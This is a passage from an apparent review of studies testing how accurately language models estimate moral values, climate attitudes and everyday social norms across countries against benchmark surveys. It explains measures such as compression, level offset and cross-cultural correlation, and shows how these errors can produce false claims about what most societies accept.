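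- *Construct equivalence* (researchers testing for it usually say "configural") means that the same questions group together in every country, as they should if they measure the same attitude.
- *Metric equivalence* means that *b* is also the same everywhere, so a given change in attitude moves the answer by the same amount.
- *Scalar equivalence* means that *a* is the same as well, so people with the same attitude give the same answer on average, whichever country they live in.

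To test these levels, researchers first fit the model separately in each country, then force *b* to be equal across countries, and then *a* as well. If the fit gets worse by more than a limit set in advance, that level fails. Comparing national averages requires the third level.

*Doping Use in High-School Students* reports such a test of attitudes to doping and moral disengagement (the ways people excuse themselves from their own moral standards) among teenagers in Italy, Romania and Turkey. Metric equivalence held across the three countries, but full scalar equivalence failed because six of the questions had different baselines. A higher average in one country could therefore reflect how students there respond to the wording. The same scales passed all the tests when boys were compared with girls.

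Differences in how people use a rating scale can change a count of societies. Suppose people in two countries disapprove of doping equally, with a true average of 5 out of 10, but people in one country habitually answer a point higher. A researcher who counts every country above 5.5 as disapproving will count only that country.

Surveys fail the scalar test often enough that failing it does not make a survey worthless. *Measurement Invariance of the WHO-5 Well-Being Index* reports that a five-question well-being scale also failed across 15 European countries, even after the researchers dropped one question to get an acceptable fit. They then let two of the baselines vary and obtained partial equivalence. A failure can also result from how people took the survey. *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse* found only construct equivalence among health professionals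 in California, urban France and urban China, but the Californians all answered online while some of the others used paper.

Survey researchers have one clear advantage over Zweigert and Kötz because their test can fail and they publish the failures. But the test needs several questions about the same attitude, so it cannot check a single question such as "Is divorce justifiable?" Many figures on world opinion come from single questions.

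### Many norms under one English word

A language model that answers in English has to choose an English word for what it counts, and that choice may determine the answer. "Most countries allow divorce" counts both divorce by decree of a Western court and Islamic repudiation, in which a husband ends the marriage by his own declaration. Michaels notes that Western courts have become more willing to recognise repudiation because Western divorce, too, can end a marriage against one spouse's will. Counting the two together is reasonable if the question is whether a marriage can end over one spouse's objection, but it would badly mislead someone asking whether wives can end a marriage as easily as husbands.

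A model can also make the opposite mistake. If it looks for countries where accident victims win tort damages, it may leave out New Zealand, even though New Zealand compensates them. English text probably makes both errors more likely, because its authors use familiar English terms for foreign institutions and may not mention institutions that have no English name. Some of these authors are comparative lawyers who presumed similarity, and a model can repeat their conclusion that the law is "much the same" without the exclusions that Zweigert and Kötz attached to it.

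It helps to ask about a specific event, such as "If a builder refuses to finish a job, in which countries will the authorities make him do it?" This leaves less room for a generous reading of "enforce", and at least one study of models' legal hallucinations (false statements of law) uses this functional method. For a claim about opinion, the equivalent question is which survey question people answered, and in which languages. More specific questions are also harder for a model to answer from memory, because many English texts state that civil law countries favour specific performance, but far fewer describe what a Danish bailiff does.

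## Models' estimates of moral values and public attitudes, checked against surveys

Opinion surveys are the best available check on claims about what people in most countries think. Researchers ask a model how the average person in Nigeria or Sweden would answer a survey question, repeat this for dozens of countries, and compare the model's estimates with the answers people there gave in the actual survey, called the *benchmark survey*.

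Suppose people in four countries rate how justifiable divorce is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The national averages are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a model estimates them as 5.6, 6.0, 6.4 and 6.8.

- The *cross-cultural correlation* is how well a model ranks societies on one question, from -1 to 1. This model gets a perfect 1.
- The *level offset* is the average amount by which its ratings are higher or lower than the survey's. Here they are 1.2 points too high.
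- *Compression* is a model's underestimation of how much societies differ, measured as the spread of its estimates divided by the spread in the survey. The ratio here is 0.2, so the model shows only a fifth of the real differences.

All four estimates are above the midpoint of 5.5, which implies that all four societies lean towards accepting divorce, but only two do. A model's estimates can rank countries perfectly and still be wrong about the consensus in some of them.

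Many studies use an easier test that pools all countries and topics into a single correlation, so that "Nigeria, divorce" and "Sweden, theft" are two points on the same graph. A model can raise its score on this test by rating theft as worse than divorce in every country, because people almost everywhere condemn theft more. A model that gave the world average for each topic, whatever the country, would get a pooled correlation of √b, where b is the share of the total variance that lies between topics. If b is one half, the correlation is 0.71.

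### From GPT-3 to GPT-4o

In 2023, Ramezani and Xu calculated pooled correlations between GPT-3's estimates of moral values and survey results. For the World Values Survey, the correlation was 0.41 when they derived the estimates from word probabilities and 0.35 when they asked the model multiple-choice questions. For Pew's survey, multiple choice gave the higher correlation, 0.66 compared with 0.50 from word probabilities.

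GPT-3's scores were more accurate for the rich West than for other countries. Outside the rich West, they overstated how acceptable survey respondents found abortion, suicide, wife-beating, political violence and the death penalty. Within the rich West, they understated how acceptable respondents found homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage. The scores also failed to show which topics divide the world, implying more disagreement about stealing than about abortion.

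Ramezani and Xu then trained the smaller GPT-2 further on the survey answers. Its pooled correlation with the World Values Survey rose from 0.27 to 0.83 on combinations of country and topic held out of training. The correlation was 0.76 when they held out whole countries, but only 0.51 when they held out whole topics. Much of the improvement probably came from learning how people in general rate each topic, which raises a pooled correlation. The extra training also lowered GPT-2's match with the moral ratings of English speakers from 0.80 to about 0.71.

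Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) at Utrecht University extended these tests in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* They reported that models' ratings vary too little between countries and are too accepting. On a scale from -1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), the average rating was -0.58 in the World Values Survey, while the five models' averages ranged from 0.10 to 0.47. The variance between countries was 0.075 in the survey and between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models, which means the models' standard deviations were roughly 0.2 to 0.5 times the survey's.

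The finding about acceptance is weak. The scores came from the probabilities of phrases such as "always justifiable" and "never justifiable", and one phrase can be more likely just because it is more common in English, so a score of zero may not match the middle of the survey's scale. The researchers also recorded missing answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, which makes the surveyed public look stricter. If a tenth of a country's respondents gave no answer and the rest averaged 5, the recorded average would be 4.5. The models were also small even for their time, with at most 774 million weights compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

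The evidence that these models misjudged disagreement is somewhat better, because the researchers also compared topics with one another. If a model captures which topics are controversial, its estimates should vary most between countries on those topics. For the World Values Survey, the correlations between real and estimated variance were all slightly negative, and none was statistically significant. Two of the models placed homosexuality among the topics on which countries most agree, although it was one of the two most divisive.

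Larger models matched the surveys better, though not reliably. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) found pooled correlations with the World Values Survey of 0.54 for GPT-3.5 and 0.50 for GPT-4o. Many models with public weights had correlations that were near zero or negative, including a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 (-0.33), while the much smaller Gemma reached 0.44. The largest errors were on political violence, suicide and theft. The errors on theft are surprising because theft is one of the topics on which the surveyed countries agree most.

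The same group obtained far higher figures by changing how it questioned the models. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) prompted each of 20 models to recall the main norms about a topic in a named country, reason about whether people in that culture would find the behaviour acceptable, and then give a score, which the researchers averaged over five attempts. The pooled correlation with the World Values Survey was 0.90 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.89 for both GPT-4o and Gemini Pro.

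GPT-4o scored 0.50 in the earlier paper and 0.89 in *EvalMORAAL*, against the same survey. The earlier prompt asked for a single rating without the steps about local norms, so asking a model to consider the country first may help a great deal. But the results also differ where the method barely changed. When word probabilities were used, Llama 3.3 had a correlation of 0.04 in the earlier paper and 0.66 in *EvalMORAAL*. *EvalMORAAL* also reports probability-based scores for GPT-4o, although the earlier paper said OpenAI's interface did not provide the necessary probabilities. The 0.90 is encouraging, but another group needs to confirm it.

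Averaged over all 20 models, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest, with the weakest results in Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. Part of this gap may be statistical, because where people condemn nearly everything on the list, their ratings vary little between topics and small errors are enough to lower the correlation. The researchers also prompted only in English.

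The models may also have memorised survey results, since Pew's data date from 2013 and researchers have discussed both surveys online for years. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a survey of family values in 32 countries whose results came out in August 2025, after the two models it tested had been trained. Across countries and questions, the correlation was 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama 3.3. Both are well below 0.90, though a survey about family life has fewer questions with easily predicted answers than a list that includes theft and terrorism.

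They also asked the models to estimate the average answer across all 32 countries, which is closer to a consensus report. GPT-4.1's estimates had a correlation of 0.68 with the survey results over 36 questions, and neither model tended to guess too high or too low overall.

The models were not consistently more accurate for Western countries. GPT-4.1 made its largest errors for Denmark, Taiwan, France, Greece and Japan, while Llama's estimates for India and South Africa were among its most accurate. When Dillion and colleagues had Llama imitate individual respondents instead, its results for India and South Africa were among its worst, though scores on this test also fall when people within a country disagree a lot. The models' stated confidence did not predict their errors well.

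### Moral values in 48 countries

The most detailed evidence of a regional error comes from *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The benchmark survey was a moral questionnaire that 90,802 people in 48 countries had completed. It comes from moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgments to a few basic concerns, and it covers six values:

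- Care, or compassion for others;
- Equality, or equal treatment and outcomes;
- Proportionality, or rewards that match merit;
- Loyalty to one's group;
- Authority, or deference to leaders and traditions;
- Purity, or the avoidance of what is degrading.

Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, describes how participants rated statements from one to five and researchers weighted their answers to match each country's population by age and sex. The researchers then asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would rate the same statements. They asked each question ten times and collected 103,680 answers. The repetition makes each estimate more stable, but the estimates can still be checked against only 48 countries.

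To measure how far a model was from a country's real moral profile, they used the Euclidean distance:

distance = √[(m₁ − s₁)² + (m₂ − s₂)² + ... + (m₆ − s₆)²]

where *m* is the model's estimate for one of the six values and *s* is the survey's figure. A model that is half a point too high on all six values has a distance of √(6 × 0.25), or about 1.22. A model that is half a point too low on all six has the same distance, so the direction of the error has to come from the plain differences.

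The distances were largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated people's overall moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate Care and Authority in the West, and they underestimated Equality and Purity in most countries, particularly less Westernised ones. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail says the models portray less WEIRD nations as "less morally concerned than they actually are". Ramezani and Xu found a similar error in GPT-3.

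English prompts might have caused the error, so the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language. They used translated questionnaires and prompted the models in the same languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations.

The questionnaire might also have been at fault, so the researchers turned to a second theory, morality-as-cooperation, which derives morality from seven ways of cooperating, such as helping relatives, returning favours and being brave. They found the same pattern with data from 63 countries in 29 languages. They ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

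Co-author Mohammad Atari suggested that models may be more accurate for countries with a freer press, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. A free press produces more text about what people value. But such countries also tend to be rich and well connected, so it is hard to say which of these factors matters.

The main sample came from the internet. In a country where many people are offline, those who fill in a moral questionnaire on a website are likely to be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than the general population. Weighting by age and sex does not correct for these differences. The models are also old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), so the result may not hold for newer systems.

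The claim about "moral concern" also depends on measurement equivalence. A model that estimates 3.8 for Nigeria when Nigerians averaged 4.3 has mispredicted their answers, but it may not have underrated their morality if Nigerians give higher ratings to almost any statement. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) warns that such rating habits can create false differences between value profiles. The second questionnaire makes it less likely that one set of statements caused the whole pattern, but it would not correct for a general habit of giving high ratings.

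### Beliefs about climate action in 125 countries

The strongest result in the models' favour comes from Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*. The paper used a Gallup survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries, which asked respondents whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and then what percentage of people in their country they thought would do so.

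The researchers wanted the models to predict answers to the second question, which asks what people think others support. Worldwide, 69% said they would contribute, but people thought that only 43% of others would. Most people are therefore willing to contribute, but probably only a minority think that most others are. Predicting the 43% well doesn't show that a model can also predict the 69%. The model might even have learned about public opinion from people who underestimate others' willingness to contribute, and could repeat their mistake when reporting on consensus.

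Powdthavee and Geiger tested small, fast versions of four models and varied how much information they put in the prompt. The table gives each model's average error in percentage points, first when the prompt contained only the country's name and then when it included the share of people who said they would contribute.

| Model | Country name only | Name and actual willingness |
| --- | --- | --- |
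| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.56 | 5.35 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.12 | 5.35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.99 | 13.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.89 |

An error of 7.56 points is good for an estimate based only on a country's name. Memorisation probably does not explain all of this accuracy, because GPT-4o mini came within 9 points and, by the dates in the paper, its training data ended before the survey's results came out. Giving the models the real willingness figure made Claude and Llama more accurate, but it made GPT-4o mini and Gemini less accurate because those two relied on it too heavily.

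With the full prompt, which added age, education, religion, income, inequality and temperature, Claude's error on test sets of countries was 4.60 points, compared with 4.79 and 4.66 for two regressions. The regressions were fitted to survey results from other countries, which the prompt did not give Claude, so matching their accuracy is respectable. But someone who already has such data can get about the same accuracy without a language model.

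The headline correlation of 0.77 is harder to interpret. It comes from the full prompt and describes the "perception gap", which the researchers calculated as

actual gap = W − P  
predicted gap = W − M

where *W* is the percentage of people who are willing, *P* is the average belief about others and *M* is the model's estimate of that belief. *W* comes from the survey in both lines. Suppose a model answered 43% for every country. It would predict a gap of 17 points where 60% are willing and 37 points where 80% are. Real gaps also tend to be larger where willingness is higher, unless beliefs about others rise just as fast. A model could therefore get a fair correlation while knowing nothing about beliefs in any particular country.

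The shared figure doesn't guarantee a high correlation, however. Gemini followed the willingness figures so closely that its predicted gaps varied little between countries, and its correlation was only 0.15. Claude did better than a simple baseline, which subtracts the average gap of 28.7 points from each country's willingness figure. The paper's confidence interval for the average gap implies that gaps vary between countries with a standard deviation of about 8.7 points. If they follow a bell curve, the baseline would miss by roughly 7 points on average, while Claude missed by 5. With only names and no survey data in the prompt, Claude missed by 7.56 points, close to the baseline.

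The 0.77 figure measures how well Claude completes a survey when the prompt already contains half of it. The 7.56 figure is more relevant to someone who asks a chatbot what people in Guinea believe without supplying any data. But it is an average over 125 countries, and all four models made larger errors in countries with lower incomes and less internet use. National income accounted for 11% to 27% of the differences in error, depending on the model.

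Powdthavee and Geiger argue that the models reasoned from the data they received. Swapping the countries' names in the full prompt hardly changed the errors, which supports this. But giving Claude false willingness figures raised its error by only 0.80 points, which was not statistically significant. If Claude had relied on those figures, its error would probably have risen more.

### Why the results differ

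GPT-4o did very well in *EvalMORAAL* and badly in Zewail and colleagues' study, and both results can be right. A pooled correlation mostly measures whether a model puts topics and countries in the right order, so it can stay high even if the model rates every Nigerian answer half a point too low. The Euclidean distance includes that error. For a claim such as "most societies consider purity important", the level of the ratings matters more than their order, because the claim depends on how many societies are above some threshold.

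The difficulty of the estimate also depends on the subject. Models in the climate study had to estimate one percentage, and a sensible guess about human nature (people underestimate each other's generosity) gets fairly close in most countries. The moral questionnaire required a profile of six values, and making the same guess for every country would miss the differences between them. Everyday manners, which researchers have tested in 90 societies, may be different again. An error of 7.56 points out of 100 cannot be converted into a distance across six five-point scales, so the studies cannot be ranked by difficulty from their errors alone.

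The choice of model made a large difference even with identical prompts. In the climate study, Gemini's error from names alone was almost twice Claude's. None of these studies therefore supports a general conclusion that language models can or cannot estimate public opinion.

Most of these studies agree that accuracy is lower for countries that are poorer, less connected or outside the West. Dillion and colleagues' results are the main exception, but their survey included few poorer countries, among them India, the Philippines, South Africa and Thailand. An estimate for Canada is likely to be more reliable than one for Chad, and claims about "most societies" call for the most caution because most societies are not rich or Western.

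### Surveys as the answer key

All these scores treat survey results as the truth, but the results are only estimates. The surveys' most basic limit is that they don't cover every country. The table compares each benchmark survey's coverage with the 199 countries on Amnesty International's death penalty list.

| Benchmark survey | Countries | Share of 199 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World Values Survey, moral topics | 55 | 28% |
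| Pew, moral attitudes | 39 | 20% |
| Family values survey | 32 | 16% |
| Moral foundations questionnaire | 48 | 24% |
| Gallup, climate action | 125 | 63% |

A majority of 199 countries is 100, so even if people in all 55 countries of the World Values Survey condemned something, that would not prove that most countries do, and neither would a model that reproduced the survey perfectly. Only the climate survey covers enough countries to settle such a claim by itself. Surveys are more likely to miss countries that are at war or whose governments forbid the questions. These countries probably also produce less text for a model to learn from, so its errors about them may be worse than any of these studies could detect.

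Testing models on only a few of a survey's countries narrows the coverage further. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) describes a test of newer models, including GPT-5.4, on 13 combinations of language and country. French is paired only with Canada, which leaves out the many French speakers in Africa.

The moral foundations questionnaire had 515 American participants in one dataset, compared with 2,357 in the World Values Survey, but 515 people are enough to estimate an average on a five-point scale to within about a tenth of a point. Who the participants are and what they are willing to say matter much more than how many there are. Someone in a country that punishes homosexuality, for example, may not give a stranger an honest opinion of it.

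Results can also differ between surveys. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the World Values Survey with the moral foundations questionnaire in the 15 countries that both covered. The two ranked countries similarly on purity, loyalty and authority, with correlations of at least 0.84. On the other three values, the correlations were weak or negative. AI models had decided which World Values Survey questions belonged to which value, so some of the disagreement may come from questions matched to the wrong value. But the surveys differed on care and equality, two of the values that Zewail and colleagues found models misjudging.

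The way researchers process the answers also adds errors. In Pew's survey, people could call a behaviour acceptable, unacceptable or "not a moral issue", and the Utrecht group scored these as 1, -1 and 0. Suppose 30% of a country call drinking alcohol acceptable, 30% unacceptable and 40% not a moral issue. The country's average score is 0, the same as if its people were evenly split between acceptable and unacceptable, even though 70% of them do not condemn drinking.

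An average can also hide the majority view on a ten-point scale. If 60% of people answer 4 and 40% answer 10, the average is 6.4, on the accepting side of the midpoint, although most people answered below it. For a consensus report, it is better to ask a model what share of people would choose each answer. Dillion and colleagues found that asking a model directly for these shares, or for the average and the spread, generally matched real opinion better than asking it the same question 500 times and treating the replies as a sample of the public.

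## Models' estimates of everyday norms in 90 societies

Surveys of moral values concentrate on contested subjects such as abortion and divorce, but most of a society's norms govern everyday behavior, like singing on a bus or answering the phone during a job interview. Language models estimate these norms well, at least for the United States, even though people seldom write them down.

### Predicting Americans' ratings

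In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus, that combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations. A sample of 555 Americans recruited online had each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked four models to estimate the average American rating of every scenario, five times each. They then compared each model's average error with how far each participant's ratings were from the same averages.

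| Model | Average error, in points | Participants further from the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

Participants could answer only in whole numbers, which put them at a slight disadvantage. Rounding the models' estimates too lowered the figures in the last column slightly, to between 96.0% and 99.6%.

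Beating individuals is a limited test, though, because participants gave their own ratings instead of guessing the average, and someone who knows what other Americans think may still disagree with them. The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. A typical scenario had about 40 ratings and a standard error of 0.32, so individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, one person's rating is on average about 1.6 points from the mean. The mean of six randomly chosen people's ratings would miss by about 0.66, so GPT-4.5 did roughly as well as a poll of six Americans. That is useful when no survey exists, but it is a less impressive result than beating all 555 participants suggests.

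Strimling and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because a rating of appropriateness mostly reflects a shared norm. The argument has some merit, since a person who would enjoy singing at a funeral may still call it inappropriate. But Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that future research could ask people to guess the average too.

The models also tended to make the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7 for reading in church, which Americans rated 6.4, and Claude's and Gemini's estimates were also too low. The researchers suspect that the models treated the scenario as someone reading alone, while Americans thought of hymns and scripture. Across all scenarios, the correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so a second model's agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the errors were independent.

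### A survey of 90 societies

A much larger survey, the Global Study of Everyday Norms, makes it possible to test models outside the United States. It collected answers from 25,422 people in 90 societies (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*). The survey combined 15 behaviours, including arguing, kissing, eating and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations, from a funeral to a public park. Participants rated the resulting 150 scenarios on a six-point scale from -2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate), so an average above zero means that a society leans towards accepting the behaviour in that situation.

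In *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, the researchers say they found more agreement between societies than they had expected. Ratings differed far more between scenarios than between societies. Many claims about what "most societies" find acceptable are therefore easy to get right, and knowledge of particular societies matters mainly when opinion is divided.

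Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used this survey as their benchmark. They told each model to imagine people from a named society rating a scenario and to reply with only the estimated average rating. They asked five times for each combination of society and scenario, or about 67,000 times per model.

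The researchers tested GPT-5 first and predicted from its results that other models would underestimate differences between societies, and would identify the pattern of those differences better for behaviours people consider vulgar. They publicly registered both predictions before testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both held for all three. The results may not describe newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers used to help prepare the paper.

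| Model | Compression | Cross-cultural correlation | Level offset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | -0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | -0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | -0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | -0.44 |

For each of the 150 scenarios, the researchers calculated the cross-cultural correlation and the compression, which is the spread of the model's estimates divided by the spread in the survey. They then averaged each measure over all the scenarios. All four models' estimates had less than half the spread between societies found in the survey.

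The models also ranked the societies poorly. Their correlations of 0.23 to 0.33 account for only about 5% to 11% of the variance between societies.

The negative level offsets mean that all four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than respondents did. The small models that the Utrecht group tested on moral values erred in the other direction, and in the study of moral values in 48 countries, errors varied by region. No fixed correction will therefore work for every subject.

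Despite these weak results, the models' estimates captured norms well in general. Within a single society, the correlation between estimates and survey averages across the 150 scenarios was between 0.83 and 0.87. The models distinguish acceptable behavior, such as talking in a park, from unacceptable behavior, such as arguing at a funeral, and pooled correlations mostly reflect this ability.

Eriksson and colleagues also compared the models with individual respondents, as in the American study. In a typical society, Claude's estimates were closer to the average than 82% of respondents were, but GPT-5.4's were closer than only 46%. Across individual societies, the figure ranged from 2% to 99%.

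### How far the survey or the prompt could explain the errors

Part of the disagreement comes from random error in the survey averages, which are based on a median of 54 ratings for each scenario in each society. Correcting for this error raised compression to between 0.47 and 0.54. A similar correction, which also allowed for variation in the models' repeated answers, raised the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40.

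The correction does not account for who took part. Participants were volunteers, and on average 70% of a society's sample were students. The researchers found that averages for students alone correlated at 0.98 with averages for all participants, but this is partly because most participants were students. A more useful check was asking GPT-5 specifically about university students, which raised its correlation with their answers only from 0.28 to 0.30. The survey also asked about religion and other values, and differences between societies on these questions correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those in nationally representative surveys. If its data on everyday norms are about as accurate, even a perfect model's correlation with them would be well below 1, but still far above 0.33.

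The prompt is harder to rule out as an explanation, because it forbade any comment and GPT-5.4 and Claude answered without reasoning first. The two models that did reason, GPT-5 and Gemini, had higher correlations, though they differ in other ways too. In *EvalMORAAL*, models recalled a country's norms before rating them and did much better, though on a different measure. Eriksson and colleagues tried asking directly how appropriate a behaviour was and, separately, using a scale from 0 to 100, but compression stayed between 0.39 and 0.55. The researchers can't say whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to draw it out.

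Within each society, the models spread their ratings of the 150 scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as respondents did, so a general tendency to avoid extreme numbers doesn't explain why they understated the differences between societies.

Two other studies partly support these findings. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being -- But Not Equally Everywhere* (2025) reports that four models understated differences in life satisfaction between countries. After accounting for factors such as income and health, these differences ranged from -2.1 to 1.0 in the survey, but mostly from -0.5 to 0.5 in the models' estimates. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested two small models on 42 questions from a survey of 30 European countries. When the prompts described respondents' age and sex but not their country, the median correlation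 between real and simulated national averages was -0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. But averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries, without a model, estimated national averages more accurately and ranked the countries about as well.

Models sometimes make countries seem too different rather than too similar. MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026) describes a test in which eight models treated national food as almost as distinctive as national currency, missing the ingredients and dishes that neighbouring countries share. The test compared the models with 80 people's expectations of how much countries differ, which are weaker evidence than a survey of what people eat.

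### Better results for kissing and flirting

GPT-5's average cross-cultural correlation was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting, 0.42 for cursing, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models' correlations followed much the same order.

To explain this order, the researchers used a survey question about what someone who disapproves of a behaviour would say is wrong with it. Their vulgarity score is the number of respondents who chose "vulgar", divided by the number who chose "vulgar", "inconsiderate" or "lacks sense". Across the 15 behaviours, this score correlated at 0.88 with the models' average accuracy. The link persisted when they allowed for how much societies differ on each scenario, so greater variation between societies on behaviours such as kissing doesn't alone explain it.

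People probably write more about foreign attitudes to public kissing than about foreign attitudes to newspapers. Eriksson and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but call it provisional because they studied only 15 behaviours. If it is right, a model's report about sexual conduct deserves more trust than its report about ordinary manners. But the evidence on kissing is incomplete, because researchers could not ask about it in Kuwait or Saudi Arabia.

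### Richer and poorer societies

All four models tended to make smaller errors for more developed societies. The researchers first removed each society's level offset, then compared the remaining error with the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The correlations ranged from -0.52 to -0.77 across 85 societies.

Most of this relationship disappeared when they allowed for two features of the survey results: how unusual a society's pattern of norms is, and how widely its average ratings vary across the 150 scenarios. On the same scale, where -1 is the strongest possible link, GPT-5's figure shrank from -0.75 to -0.14, Gemini's from -0.77 to -0.17 and Claude's from -0.66 to -0.05. GPT-5.4's went from -0.52 to 0.15. The adjusted figures for Claude and GPT-5.4 were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

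The second feature matters because ratings in less developed societies tended to lie closer together. A model that spreads its ratings too widely everywhere will make larger errors there, regardless of how much it has learned about the society. Careless answers would also pull a society's averages closer together, and the survey paper by Eriksson and colleagues notes that the share of respondents who passed an attention check varied dramatically between societies. However, development and the spread of ratings are so closely related (a correlation of 0.71) that the adjustment can't fully separate them.

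The models were not clearly better at estimating how Western societies differ from the world average than at estimating how African or Asian societies do. The researchers measured how much of each society's difference from that average a model reproduced, with 1 meaning all of it. The figures were 0.18 to 0.29 for the West, 0.18 to 0.33 for Africa and 0.26 to 0.44 for Asia. A model's claim about a rich country may be more accurate mainly because that country's norms are closer to the pattern that models predict everywhere.

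### Local languages and unnamed societies

English prompts might hide what a model has learned from text in other languages, so the researchers repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the languages of the original survey. Cross-cultural correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and average errors fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points. Compression improved more, with Claude's figure rising from 0.41 to 0.82. That closed 69% of its gap to 1, compared with 22% to 53% for the other models.

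Estimates can vary more between societies without being more accurate. If a model uses the rating scale differently in Turkish and in German, its estimates for Turkey and Germany will differ even if it has no information about either society. To check this, the researchers asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four of their languages. Using each society's own language brought the estimated differences between societies closer to the real ones for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but neither gain was larger than its standard error. GPT-5 and Claude did not improve.

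Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow a cleaner comparison, because people in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire. A line relating a model's estimated differences between the two societies to the surveyed differences would have a slope of 1 if the model fully captured them. The slopes ranged from -0.02 to 0.10 in English and from -0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic, so the models captured almost none of the differences. Asking a model about each of the 22 Arab League countries in turn may therefore produce much the same answer 22 times, and a tally of those answers would contain little more information than a single answer.

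The models were no better at estimating how norms had changed over time. For 26 societies, the researchers compared the models' estimates for today and for twenty years earlier with surveys from both periods. Guessing that every norm had become more permissive would have given the right direction of change in 56% of scenarios. Gemini was right in 65%, and the other three models were right in 46% to 52%.

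Finally, the researchers asked for ratings without naming a society. In three models, the resulting ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States. In Claude, they were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. The ratings were closer to the model's estimates for the United States than to the average of its estimates for all 90 societies. They did not match real American norms especially well. When the researchers ranked the surveyed societies by how close their actual norms were to these ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th. When a question names no society, models therefore seem to base their answers on their own estimates of American norms.

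### From compression to false majorities

Suppose a model estimates the rating in every society and someone counts those above zero. If ratings follow a bell curve across societies, the share that appears to accept a behaviour is

share = Φ[(m + d) / (c × s)]

where *m* is the true average across societies, *s* is the true standard deviation, *c* is compression, *d* is the level offset and Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The following figures are an illustration, not survey results. They assume a true average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6, which is realistic because the models' estimates had standard deviations of 0.25 to 0.29, or a little under half of 0.6.

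| Case | Compression | Offset | Societies that appear to accept the behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True ratings | 1 | 0 | 69% |
| Compression alone | 0.47 | 0 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | -0.19 | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | -0.32 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | -0.44 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | -0.64 | 9% |

Compression exaggerates the majority, from 69% to 86%, because it pulls dissenting societies towards the average and across the zero line. Compression alone can't reverse the majority because it leaves the average unchanged, but an offset can. In GPT-5.4's figures, nine in ten societies appear to reject a behaviour that more than two thirds accept. Claude's figures give nearly the right share, but only because its two errors cancel out.

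The danger is greatest when the average is close to zero. With an average of 1.5 instead of 0.3, every row of the table would show at least 99% of societies accepting the behaviour. The offsets are averages over 150 scenarios, so the error for a particular behaviour could be larger, smaller or in the other direction. A chatbot may also answer "most societies accept this" without first estimating the norms of any individual society, in which case the formula doesn't describe its answer.

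The formula does not include the cross-cultural correlation. A model could get the number of accepting societies right and still be wrong about which ones they are.

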